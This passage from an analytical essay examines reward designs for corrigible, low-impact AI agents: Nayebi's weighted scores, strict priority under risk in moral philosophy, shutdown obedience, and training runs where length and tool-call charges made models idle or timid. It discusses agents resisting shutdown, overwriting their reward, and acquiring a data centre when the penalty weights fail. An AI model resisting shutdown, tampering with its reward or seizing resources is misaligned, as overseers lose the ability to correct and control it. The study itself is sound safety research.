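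Like any linear charge, the method therefore cannot hold a fixed limit if the task's value has no upper bound. In a talk in January 2026, Nayebi raised this objection to earlier proposals that relied on a finite penalty. The new proposal avoids it only by bounding the task score at B. The guarantee fails if a designer sets B at 1 and then gives the agent a task worth 1,000.

It also fails if penalties can be arbitrarily small, because no finite ratio works for all of them. Nayebi argues that for any given set of measures the penalty takes only finitely many values, so there is a smallest one. That is reasonable in a small model, but electricity, money and access time can be divided so finely that the smallest penalty could be tiny.

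Nayebi suggests two remedies. One is to round every impact up to a multiple of some step. With a step of 0.01, the required ratio is 200 however small the real impacts are. But an impact of a millionth is then penalized as much as one of 0.01, so an agent that can't avoid some impact has no reason to prefer the smaller one. The other remedy is to penalize only impact above an allowance, which amounts to a budget. The penalty just above the allowance can still be tiny, so with an allowance of 0.05 and a ratio of 200, the agent might go up to 0.06 if the task rewarded it enough.

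### When the weights have to last

Most agents act over many steps, and the weights then have to outweigh everything an action could change later as well as its immediate benefit. Nayebi's theorem for this case again adds up the five scores in each round and discounts later rounds by γ. It uses three safety margins, one each for deference, truthfulness and low impact:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
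Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅

Each margin is the least the agent gains in the current round by correcting one kind of violation. To apply the theorem, all three must exceed

2 × B_max × γ/(1 − γ),

where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the largest score possible in one round. This is the most that the correction could cost in later rounds, if every later score went from its maximum to its minimum.

The low-impact margin alone makes this condition very restrictive. Since |c_min| is at most 1, Δ₃ is less than α₄. The first three weights each exceed α₄, so B_max exceeds 4α₄. The condition therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), which holds only if γ is below 1/9.

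Together, the three margins lower the limit on γ to 1/11. In the best case, |c_min| = 1, the task weight is negligible, and the other four weights are close to 2, 1, 1 and 1. Each margin is then about 1 and B_max is about 5, so γ must satisfy 1 > 10γ/(1 − γ). For smaller penalties, the limit is |c_min|/(9 + 2|c_min|), which is about 0.001 when the smallest penalized impact is 0.01.

In an appendix to the first version, Nayebi gives a looser limit of 1/3 for the best case. Nayebi gets this limit by raising α₄ to widen the low-impact margin, but doesn't account for the other three weights, which have to stay above α₄ and so raise B_max too. Nayebi revised the paper in November 2025, and the version published in February 2026 has the same margins and condition.

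With a discount factor of 1/11, all later rounds together count for a tenth as much as the current one. An agent that plans a long project needs a factor closer to 0.99, which makes later rounds together count 99 times as much. The low-impact margin would then be almost 800 times too small, or worse.

For higher discount factors γ, the appendix suggests clipping rewards, which means capping their size. If the same cap M applies in every round, an agent can gain at most 2M now by correcting a violation, while the condition allows for a later loss of 2M × γ/(1 − γ). Clipping therefore can't help once γ reaches 1/2, unless designers clip later rounds more tightly than the current one, which would reduce the weight of future rewards much as lowering γ would.

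The theorem has a second difficulty when the agent's scores or planning contain errors. Its bound on the probability of a violation multiplies those errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. With γ below 1/11, the multiplier for ten rounds is more than 2.5 billion. When an agent discounts the future so heavily, misbehaving in round ten barely lowers its total score, so a nearly perfect score is very little evidence that it behaves well in that round.

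A long-horizon agent can misbehave when the condition fails, though it won't necessarily, since a single action will rarely reverse every later score. With the weights above (201 on impact and 1 on the task) and γ = 0.99, suppose that acquiring a data centre has an impact of 0.9, charged once, and raises the task score from −1 to 1 in every later round. The charge is about 181 points and the later gains are worth 198, so the agent would acquire it if its other scores stayed the same, even though these weights were supposed to rule out any impact above 0.01.

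A ratio of 20,000 instead of 200 would prevent that purchase. But larger weights can't stop an agent from accepting some impact now to avoid more later, because the same weight applies to both. A true lexicographic agent that compares total impact would do this too, although it would never accept more total impact to gain task reward.

### The case for separate scores

Nayebi presents the five scores as a way around an impossibility result. The result covers environments where the agent earns nothing after shutdown, some catastrophes earn positive reward, and one action lets the agent replace all later rewards with a number more than twice as large as any real reward. Nayebi argues that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in all of these environments, because an agent that maximizes a single reward will resist shutdown when it expects to earn more by continuing, and will overwrite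 its reward when it can.

This is a good argument against relying on a task reward alone, but a weaker one against using a single number, because Nayebi's agent also adds its scores into one number and maximizes the discounted total. Nayebi acknowledges this and replies that the gaps between the weights preserve the priority order, which is right for a single round with a bounded task.

Keeping the scores separate still has practical advantages. When training merges human judgements of obedience, caution and usefulness into one learned reward, nobody can easily tell how much usefulness would outweigh a lapse in caution. With separate scores, the designer sets that trade-off and can test the resource meter without testing the task score. If the agent compares the scores in order of priority instead of adding them, as in the first method of Skalse and colleagues, the task score doesn't need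 an upper bound.

Shakerinava and colleagues caution that lexicographic objectives suit only aims that people would never trade against each other, which may be uncommon in practice. Ordinary resource use doesn't fit, since most people would spend another hour of computing time to get a better medical diagnosis. They suggest a more natural use, which is keeping an AI inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. An agent can write software in many ways without acquiring any access outside its sandbox. Those ways all tie on the first aim because they involve zero outside access, so the agent can choose the one that does the task best, provided it is certain that each of them stays at zero.

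## Can strict priority guide an agent that is uncertain?

Suppose an agent must choose between two plans. Plan A uses 10 units of resources and has a 99% chance of completing the task. Plan B always fails and also uses 10 units, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping early and using 9. Expected use is 10 units for A and 9.999 for B, so an agent that gives strict priority to minimizing expected resource use chooses B, however valuable the task is.

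The task counts only when two plans tie exactly, and uncertainty makes exact ties very rare. If an agent's estimates of expected use are spread evenly between 0 and 10 units in steps of 0.001, two unrelated plans tie about once in 10,000 comparisons. With steps of a millionth, they tie about once in 10 million. In the sandbox example, many programs tie at zero outside access only if the agent is certain of the zero. If it estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that a useless program accidentally opens an outside connection, and a two-in-a-billion chance that a good one does, it picks the useless program.

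This is another result of the failure of continuity described earlier. Any chance of stopping early, however small, changes plan B from forbidden to required.

Ranking plans by expected use doesn't put a ceiling on use either. A plan C that uses 2 units 99% of the time and 800 units 1% of the time has an expected use of 9.98, so the agent prefers it to both A and B. Designers might instead choose an absolute rule, such as never using more than 100 units. The agent then needs a way to handle plans that might break the rule.

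### How much risk of breaking an absolute rule?

Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with absolute prohibitions. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. A moral theory might permit killing an attacker but absolutely forbid killing an innocent person, and nobody knows whether this skier is acting on purpose. Someone who accepts the theory has to decide how sure they must be that the skier is an attacker before they may shoot.

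Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to every theory with lexical priority, the philosophers' term for strict priority. In these theories, the higher consideration outweighs any amount of some lesser good when the agent is certain that the higher consideration applies. Huemer varies only the probability p that an act violates the higher consideration, and finds that only three policies are possible.

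One policy is to reject any act that might break the rule. Under a 100-unit rule, this excludes nearly every plan, since any program might hang and any meter might be wrong. The opposite policy is to reject an act only when it is certain to break the rule. An agent that is 99.9% sure of breaking the rule could then go ahead if the task were valuable enough, and the rule would almost never apply. The remaining policy is to reject an act if the probability of breaking the rule is above a threshold, such as 5%, and otherwise to weigh the risk against the benefits. Huemer argues that this policy, though it seems sensible for a single act, leads to contradictory verdicts about several acts together.

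Lee-Stronach defends lexical priority in *Moral priorities under risk* (2017) and in a thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018). Lee-Stronach separates three problems, called permissiveness, low risk and agglomeration, and answers each differently.

### Infinite penalties

The permissiveness problem rests on the premises that breaking the rule is infinitely bad and that an agent may choose any option with the highest expected value. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is infinity. A plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding 100 units therefore has the same expected value as a plan that is certain to do so, and the agent may choose either. A barrier charge, which rises to infinity at the budget, has this flaw whenever the agent can't control its resource use exactly.

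Lee-Stronach rejects the first premise. Lexical priority puts one consideration before another, but it doesn't make the first infinitely more important. An agent can instead keep two finite scores, work out the expected value of each, and compare them in order of priority. In Lee-Stronach's example, an official who puts pedestrians' lives strictly above passengers' enjoyment is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Pedestrians have a 5% chance of being careless at either limit. Carelessness would lower the safety score by 1,000 points at the higher limit and 2 points at the present one, so the expected losses are 50 and 0.1 points, and the official keeps the present limit.

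With a resource limit, this method correctly ranks a one-in-a-billion chance of an overrun as better than a guaranteed overrun, but the same method also selected plan B.

### Ignoring small chances

The low-risk problem arises because the two-score method counts every possibility, however improbable. Suppose a higher speed limit would make pedestrians so alert that their chance of being careless fell from 45% to 0.1%. The expected loss would be 1 point at the higher limit and 0.9 points at the present one, so the official would still keep the present limit. Critics find it absurd that such an unlikely harm should determine the choice regardless of the benefits.

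Lee-Stronach replies that agents should leave a possibility out of the calculation if it is much less likely than the most likely alternative, for example if the odds are below 1 to 99. The official then ignores the 0.1% chance, calculates an expected loss of zero for the higher limit, and raises the limit.

Under this rule, the agent also chooses plan A. The odds that plan B stops early are 1 to 999, so the agent ignores that possibility, treats both plans as using exactly 10 units, and picks A because it works. But if B stops early 2% of the time, the odds are 1 to 49. The agent then counts the possibility and chooses B again, because B's expected use is 9.98 units. Ignoring small chances restores a tie only when small chances alone broke it. Most plans have several fairly likely levels of use, so their averages will still differ.

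The rule is also risky for a designer who wants a ceiling, because very large overruns tend to be rare. If a process has a 0.5% chance of running out of control and using a million units, it adds 5,000 units to expected use, and an agent with a threshold of 1 to 99 ignores all of them. Lee-Stronach replies that the threshold should vary with the stakes, and should be whichever one gives the best expected results as a general policy, given the agent's limited time, evidence and ability. That would probably lower the threshold for runaway processes, but it makes the reply depend on the agent's limitations. Lee-Stronach concedes that a more capable agent might be able to take tiny probabilities into account. That would bring the problem back, and strict priority would work worse as the agent improved.

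Another weakness, which Martin Smith (2025) identifies in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, is that the result depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. If ten pills in a pile of 10 million identical pills are poisoned and the rest cure headaches, a person who ignores chances below 1 in 5 million can't ignore the 1 in a million chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is only 1 in 10 million, so if each pill counts as a separate outcome, the person ignores all ten. Splitting the safe pills in the same way leaves no outcomes to consider. An odds-based threshold prevents this because it always keeps the most likely outcome, but Smith shows that finer descriptions can still change the result.

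Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation, and using probabilities only to weigh the rest. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, but drawing a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would not. "X or Y" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so dividing a risk into small pieces cannot make it negligible.

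An agent with a resource limit could then ignore the chance that someone has corrupted the billing system, but not the chance that an ordinary job runs long. This filters overruns better than a probability threshold does, but it doesn't lead the agent to choose plan A. If plan B sometimes stops early through ordinary variation, the agent has to count that one-in-a-thousand chance, because it needs no explanation, and so it chooses B. By the same reasoning, an agent couldn't hand over a pill when only one in 10 million is poisoned. Designers would also need some way to teach an agent how abnormal each outcome is.

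### Can the threshold be derived?

A threshold of 5% seems arbitrary, since nothing obvious changes between 4.9% and 5.1%. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to do that well or better, and for some level it is more likely. Choosing the dominated option is therefore hard to defend. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads.

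Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house. From best to worst, the outcomes are keeping a real promise, enjoying the game with no promise broken, painting when there was no promise, and breaking a real promise. If the chance that they promised is at least 50%, painting dominates going to the game. At 49%, the game offers a 51% chance of one of the two best outcomes and painting only 49%, so neither dominates. The threshold follows from the ranking, so there is no need to compare infinities.

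An agent unsure whether it has permission to use a server is in a similar position. Dominance would require it to refrain if the chance that it lacks permission is at least 50%. But a 49% risk is far too high for a serious limit to allow, as Tarsney recognizes in the case of a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. Tarsney presents dominance as a minimum requirement, to which a theory can add stricter ones.

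The derivation also requires that keeping the rule be the best possible outcome. A resource charge doesn't make it so, because it only subtracts points for overruns. Suppose doing nothing scores zero for certain, while acting scores 20 points if all goes well and minus infinity if there is an overrun. Even when the chance of an overrun is 99%, doing nothing doesn't dominate acting, because only acting has any chance of scoring 20 points. With an ordinary charge, dominance therefore puts almost no limit on what the agent acquires.

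### A hundred small risks

Wherever the threshold comes from, agglomeration remains a problem. Suppose each job an agent runs has its own budget, and the agent may run any job with at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The agent runs 100 independent jobs with a 1% chance each. The rule allows every one of them, but the chance of an overrun somewhere is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each job carried the full 5% risk, the combined risk would be over 99%. Running all 100 jobs, considered as a single act, exceeds the rule's limit many times over.

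Jackson and Smith illustrate the point with two skiers, each threatening a different group of ten people. If each has a 4% chance of being innocent, a 5% threshold permits shooting either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84%, so the threshold forbids shooting both. This violates Huemer's principle that if doing A is right whether or not one does B, and doing B is right whether or not one does A, then doing both is right. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases such as a bomb that is defused by cutting either of two wires but explodes if both are cut. Jobs that share a budget resemble the bomb, since whether one job is acceptable depends on what the others use, so the contradiction arises only for jobs with separate budgets.

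An obvious reply is to apply the limit to the whole plan. Keeping the total risk at 5% would then allow each of the 100 jobs at most about a 0.05% chance of an overrun. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible, because a country that holds millions of trials will almost certainly convict an innocent person, however careful each court is. If each juror instead had a personal risk allowance, the standard of proof would depend on which trials the jurors had served on before.

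The complaint about jurors has less force for an AI, since computing jobs have no claim to equal treatment, but the problem of scale remains. An agent that runs a million jobs under a lifetime limit of 5% can allow each job only about a 1-in-20-million chance of an overrun, which may mean it can run nothing. If each of 1,000 copies of the agent has its own 5% limit, at least one overrun is practically certain. The designers also have to define what counts as a single plan, or the agent can reset its limit by starting a new one.

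In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply to Jackson and Smith that moral constraints protect individual people, so risks to different people need not be added together. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a war by picking one of ten cities at random and launching a missile at it. Each city has a million inhabitants. No individual has more than a 10% chance of dying, so a 10% limit per person permits the attack. But the same limit forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. Separate limits for separate owners of resources would fail in the same way. If each of ten data centres had a 10% limit on its risk of being seized, an agent could pick one at random and seize it.

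Tarsney would assess each choice separately and permit a combination of choices if each one is permissible. That removes the contradiction, but the agent still runs all 100 jobs with a 63% chance of an overrun. It also gives odd results when one action has several effects. If a marksman could shoot the two skiers separately, shooting both with a single bullet counts as two permissible choices. If the only possible shot would hit both, it counts as a single choice and is too risky. Likewise, an agent could start 100 jobs with one command if it could also start them individually, but not if the system offered them only as a batch. Tarsney accepts these results as the least implausible ones available to an absolutist.

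Lee-Stronach argues that the contradiction comes from an incomplete rule. A theory must specify whether the rule applies to each risk separately or to the chance of any violation, and the agent can then make one consistent calculation. This is correct, but the threshold can still produce a bad answer. Suppose the agent lists every combination of jobs that might overrun. The most likely outcome, with a probability of about 37%, is that none does. The next most likely outcomes, in which only one particular job overruns, are each 99 times less likely. With a threshold of 1 to 50, the agent drops every outcome that contains an overrun, so it treats an overrun as impossible when the chance of at least one is about 63%. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the agent group the overruns together before it applies the threshold.

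For many resources, it is better to limit the total extra amount used than the number of overruns. One job that uses 10 extra units may hardly matter, unlike one innocent death. If each overrun is 10 units, the 100 jobs use 10 extra units on average, and the chance that they use more than 50 is about 1 in 2,000. Designers could allow 50 extra units for the whole batch and require the chance of exceeding that to stay below 0.1%. This works less well if the jobs can all fail for the same reason, and not at all if a single overrun is disastrous.

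Huemer's remedy is to give up strict priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, a violation with probability p has weight pW. Lee-Stronach's thesis develops a related option that caps the total value of the lesser good. This keeps strict priority between certain outcomes but allows trade-offs between risks. If a task is worth at most 10 points and an overrun subtracts 1,000, no task justifies an overrun that is certain to occur, but a task worth the full 10 points justifies a chance of up to 1%. The agent can then evaluate every risk, and success at the task affects its choice even when the options' risks of an overrun aren't exactly equal. The designers still have to decide whether the cap covers each task or all tasks together. If it covers them all, later tasks add almost nothing, and the agent becomes steadily less willing to take any risk for them. In either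 case this is a large finite charge, like Nayebi's weighted scores, and it limits the agent only while the cap holds.

### Strict priority for a shutdown command

The strongest recent case for strict priority in AI safety is about obeying a shutdown command. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make it in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They want an agent that never blocks a shutdown its user has ordered, never causes one the user hasn't ordered, and otherwise does its task well. "Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others, so no number of small gains adds up to a large one.

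Benavoli and colleagues begin with an ordinary score, the task's value plus a bonus for obeying the command. Like Nayebi's weights, the bonus has to exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying, so no finite bonus is enough for an unlimited number of tasks. An infinite bonus makes the agent useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8 and the agent can't tell a good plan from a poor one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a pair of scores, comparing obedience first and the task second, and prove that this satisfies all their requirements.

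The proof works because obedience takes only two values and the agent chooses between them directly. All obedient plans tie exactly, so the agent chooses among them by how well they accomplish the task. If plans only changed the probability of a successful shutdown, these ties would disappear, and the agent might give up the task to make shutdown a billionth more likely. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this problem for broader rules. A robot that puts "do not kill" strictly first might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive could cause a death. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. They don't settle how to build such a ranking into a working system.

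A resource limit can have the same advantage if it applies to an action the agent controls instead of an uncertain result. One example is "Never submit a request for more than 100 processors." If the agent can be sure of its own requests, all plans without a forbidden request tie exactly under this limit, so it can choose the plan most likely to succeed. Some moral absolutists similarly apply their rules to what a person intends, because people know their own intentions better than the consequences. Jackson and Smith doubt that anyone can be completely certain even of their own intentions, but a computer can check a request before sending it. However, this limit is narrower, since it doesn't cover processors that the agent obtains without a request or through another program it has started.

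## Do charged agents become idle or timid in training?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some language models trained with charges for tokens and tool calls learned to answer with very little reasoning or to stop using their tools. Some did so even when the charges were so small that doing the task properly would have scored better. An agent that weighed benefit against charge perfectly would sit idle only if the charge exceeded the benefit of the task, but training doesn't reliably produce such agents. Because the experiments charge for tokens and tool calls, they measure resource use rather than acquisition, and few of them use a steeply rising charge.

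### How training magnifies a small charge

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16, and a grader scores each one. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every attempt in the group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

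Dividing by the standard deviation can give a tiny charge a large effect on training. Suppose four attempts at a hard problem all fail, after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Without a charge, they all score zero. With a charge of a thousandth of a point per 1,000 tokens, they score between −0.001 and −0.004, and their advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A charge a hundred times larger gives the same advantages. If two of the four attempts had succeeded, the advantages would have been close to 1 for success and −1 for failure. So when every attempt fails, training pushes the model towards brevity about as hard as it pushes it towards correct answers when half succeed.

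Such groups are much more common on hard problems than on easy ones. If each of 16 attempts has a 20% chance of success, all of them fail about 3% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, all of them fail about 85% of the time. Saving resources is also easier to learn than solving problems, because a model can save on any problem by stopping sooner, while training can reinforce a correct answer only after the model happens to produce one.

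A model that has stopped acting may not recover. If it fails every attempt without calling a tool, the attempts all get the same score and their advantages are zero. The model also no longer makes the calls from which it could have learned that using tools improves its score.

### Models that reason too little

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps with 16 attempts per problem. They varied only the reward between runs. In most of the runs below, a correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.3 that shrank linearly with length. Three of these runs also applied a length term to wrong answers, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Another run used a linear charge of up to 0.3 points on every answer, right or wrong. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the 500 problems in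 the MATH-500 test set, using 5,553 tokens per problem on average.

| Length charge | After 400 steps | After 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| Correct answers only, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| Wrong answers too, weight 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
| Wrong answers too, weight 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 tokens | 61.8%, 991 tokens |
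| Wrong answers too, weight 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 tokens | 66.2%, 1,453 tokens |
| Same charge on every answer | 86.8%, 3,279 tokens | 68.0%, 561 tokens |

At 400 steps every run looked successful, using fewer tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, but all except one had collapsed by the end.

Lee and colleagues conclude that charging wrong answers is the main cause, because it gives the model something to optimize in groups where every attempt fails. As the attempts get closer in length, the advantage per token of difference grows without limit, so an answer one token shorter than the others can earn as much credit as one a thousand tokens shorter. The paper describes the advantages themselves as growing to infinity, but none can exceed about 3.9 in a group of 16.

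The evidence against charging wrong answers is weaker than the table suggests. Each weight had only one run, and one of the two runs that did not charge wrong answers also collapsed. The printed formula for the three weighted runs also deducts more for short wrong answers than for long ones, which would encourage long wrong answers. If the training code followed that formula, the proposed mechanism can't explain those collapses. Lee and colleagues also tested a published method, GRPO-LEAD, whose printed formula gives every wrong answer a flat −1 and charges only correct ones. It ended at 55.8%. The result for the plain charge on every answer doesn't have this ambiguity, and it shows that a modest linear charge can ruin a model.

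Even the run that survived became timid. Its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems. It solved 3 of 30 problems on AIME 2025, compared with 9 before training. The 59% saving on MATH-500 came with much larger losses on problems that need long reasoning.

The collapsed models balanced accuracy and length poorly, even by the score they were trained to maximize. On MATH-500, the model with the plain charge started at a net score of about 0.68 (0.89 for accuracy minus 0.20 for length), rose to about 0.75 after 400 steps, and then fell to 0.66.

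A larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did even worse. In *Order-Grad*, Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave it 1 point for a correct answer, minus a linear charge that reached 0.2 at the maximum length of 3,072 tokens. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the model solved 22.4% of problems on a single try before training, 42.3% after GRPO without a charge, and 15.7% after GRPO with the charge. Even if all its answers had run to the maximum length, the model trained without the charge would have had a net score of about 0.22, while the model trained with it could have scored at most about 0.16, even with answers of zero length.

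Parmas and colleagues avoided the collapse by changing which answers are charged. Their method compares answers in groups of four, rewards correctness in the best two and charges only the two longest. The model then solved 40.3% of problems, compared with 40.6% for the same method with no length charge, and its answers became much shorter. The charge still rises linearly with the number of tokens, but an answer that is already among the shorter ones gains little by shrinking further, so training doesn't keep pushing answers towards zero length.

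### Agents that stop using tools

The clearest case of idleness involves tool calls. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to answer questions using web search, web pages, Python code and local files. They used OTC-PO, a 2025 method, as a baseline. It judges each attempt against the fewest calls made by any correct attempt in its group, so the standard tightens as the model makes fewer calls.

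After 300 steps, the largest model's use of tools under OTC-PO fell to one call per hundred attempts. When Ye and colleagues trained it for 1,000 steps, it again stopped making calls, and its success rate in training fell too. The two smaller models didn't collapse. Size may not be the reason, because the largest model had a higher learning rate, which makes each training update bigger. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation either, since CARE-PO, Ye and colleagues' proposed method, didn't collapse at the same learning rate.

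An agent can start making too few tool calls long before it stops making them altogether. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 21.4% correctly with 6.22 calls per question before training. After OTC-PO, it answered 15.6% correctly with 1.11 calls, and with CARE-PO's low-effort setting, it answered 19.8% correctly with 2.74 calls.

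### Rewards that make idleness pay less

CARE-PO multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor instead of subtracting a charge. A correct answer has a value of 1. A wrong one earns partial credit for the share of the necessary evidence that the agent found, but always less than a third of a point. The efficiency factor is

1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u)),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, γ sets how sharply the factor responds, and u is the number of calls divided by a budget. Missing evidence and repeated calls raise u further.

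Suppose the budget is 4 calls, γ is 1 and the agent finds all the evidence without repeating a call. A correct answer then scores 1.23 with 2 calls, 1.00 with 4, 0.62 with 8 and 0.50 with 20. Because the factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5, a correct answer always scores at least 0.5, and a wrong one scores less than 0.5 however few calls it uses. With no calls, a wrong answer scores zero and a correct one scores 1.00, the same as a correct answer that uses all 4 calls, so a lucky guess earns no bonus for saving calls.

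Ye and colleagues set each budget before training. Another model reduces a successful solution to its essential steps, and the number of those steps becomes the budget, which was 3 to 5 calls in their training tasks. Unlike OTC-PO's standard, this budget doesn't tighten as the agent improves. Ye and colleagues also add the existing successful solution to each group of eight attempts. If all eight attempts make no calls and fail, the solution's score raises the group's average above zero. Under the standard GRPO formula, each idle attempt then has an advantage of about −0.35 instead of zero, so training still discourages idleness.

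In the last fifth of training, fewer than 3% of attempts made no calls at any of the three model sizes. On GAIA, a benchmark of long research tasks, the largest model's success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4% at the low-effort setting, while its calls fell from 10.66 to 5.20 per question. But the 9-billion-parameter model made too few calls on easier questions, and its accuracy on one set, 2Wiki, fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. Ye and colleagues didn't remove the fixed budget and the added solution one at a time, so the experiments don't show which of them prevents the collapse.

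The bounded factor protects against idleness by making the charge much weaker at high use. In the example, the agent loses 0.38 points by going from 4 to 8 calls, but only 0.12 by going from 8 to 20. This is close to the opposite of a steeply rising charge. A hard cap stops the agent from going past 20 calls.

Slack budgets charge only for calls above the budget, like the linear wall described earlier. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate simulated banks, calendars, shops and other services. They set each budget at one and a half times the number of calls in a reference solution, rounded up, so a task with a four-call solution has a budget of six. Making eight calls on that task loses only 0.025 points, while a perfect attempt earns 1.3.

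They tested variants of this charge on a model with 4 billion parameters. On BFCL Multi-Turn, a test of long sequences of tool calls, the model scored 29.0 with the slack budget, 25.0 with no charge for extra calls, and 22.4 when the charge began immediately above the reference number. A reference solution contains only the calls that turned out to be necessary, but an agent that doesn't know the answer may have to look things up first. Charging for those lookups lowered the score more than leaving calls free did. But on T-Eval, another benchmark, the version without slack scored slightly higher than the one with it.

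A designer can also make the charge depend on how hard the task is. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, multiply each attempt's reward by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(c − c_min)),

where d is the share of the group's attempts that failed, c is the number of calls in this attempt, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the charge. If only 1 of 16 attempts succeeds, d is 15/16, so the charge can remove at most a sixteenth of its reward. If all 16 succeed, the charge can remove nearly all of it. At least 2 of the 16 attempts have to work without tools, which gives the algorithm direct evidence of whether the task needs them.

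Compared with ordinary GRPO, this method cut tool calls by 18% to 25% across three models and improved their average scores. Some of the improvement may come from another change, which gave more weight to words the model was unsure of when its answer was right. As with the earlier charge that took a share of the score, the incentive reverses when scores are negative. Badly formatted attempts score −1, so they do better if they make more calls.

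### A hard cut-off and a better optimizer

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that researchers have blamed the charges for problems caused by faults in the training algorithm. They used a simple length penalty that gives no reward to an answer longer than 4,000 tokens. All correct answers within the limit earn the same reward, so there is no direct reward for shortening them further.

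With standard GRPO, this limit shortened the answers of DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, but the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. Liu and colleagues made three changes to the training. One was to divide scores by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 problems instead of each group's own. Another was to relax a rule that stops training from making unlikely words much more probable in one update, because it had been blocking words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", with which the model often starts a new line of reasoning.

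The third change dealt with groups of attempts that all had the same result. At the start of training, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half the problems, mostly because the attempts were too long. Later, all 16 succeeded on about 40% of the problems, typically easy ones with short answers. Liu and colleagues discarded both kinds of group and drew new problems to replace them. Without this step, the model settled at about 2,000 tokens even though it could have used 4,000 without a charge. A model can therefore become timid even when the resources it leaves unused carry no charge.

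With all three changes, answers were 69% shorter on average across five mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy rose slightly on every one. Liu and colleagues then tried several more elaborate length penalties with the same training recipe, but these only traded accuracy against length.

Their result fits the arithmetic of failed groups. If the whole batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, a difference of 0.001 between two wrong answers becomes an advantage of 0.002 instead of something close to 1, so a small charge stays small. Better training would plausibly have prevented some of the collapses under linear charges, but Liu and colleagues didn't retest the plain charge on every answer that Lee and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues' recipe also didn't always preserve accuracy. When they applied it to another model, Nemotron-8B, with a limit of 6,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from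 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute this to the quality of the public training data, and they recovered the loss by merging some of the trained model's changes back into the original.

### Steep charges and strict orders

A convex charge has one advantage in training, because it makes the last few units of saving nearly worthless. Under a quadratic charge, cutting use from 100 units to 99 saves almost 200 times as much as cutting it from 1 to zero. Lee and colleagues tested two published methods that do the opposite, rewarding each saved token more as the answer gets shorter, and both collapsed. GRPO-LEAD's reward for a correct answer falls exponentially with length, and ReCut divides the reward by the length.

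The fix that Lee and colleagues propose, ACOER, uses a convex charge, though only on correct answers. The charge for an extra token is six times as high at the budget as for an empty answer. The budget follows the recent average length of correct answers, and the weight of the charge rises slowly while accuracy holds and falls faster when accuracy drops. The model ended at 88.4% on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens, and it kept its accuracy on OlympiadBench. It still became somewhat timid on the hardest fifth of the MATH-500 difficulty scale, where accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. This was one run with several changes at once, so the convex shape may not explain the result. Ye and colleagues argue for a fixed budget, but ACOER's budget moves and neither method collapsed.

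A convex charge doesn't remove the problem with failed groups. If the charge applies to wrong answers and the algorithm divides by each group's standard deviation, even tiny differences in charge at the low end of a steeply rising curve can produce large advantages.

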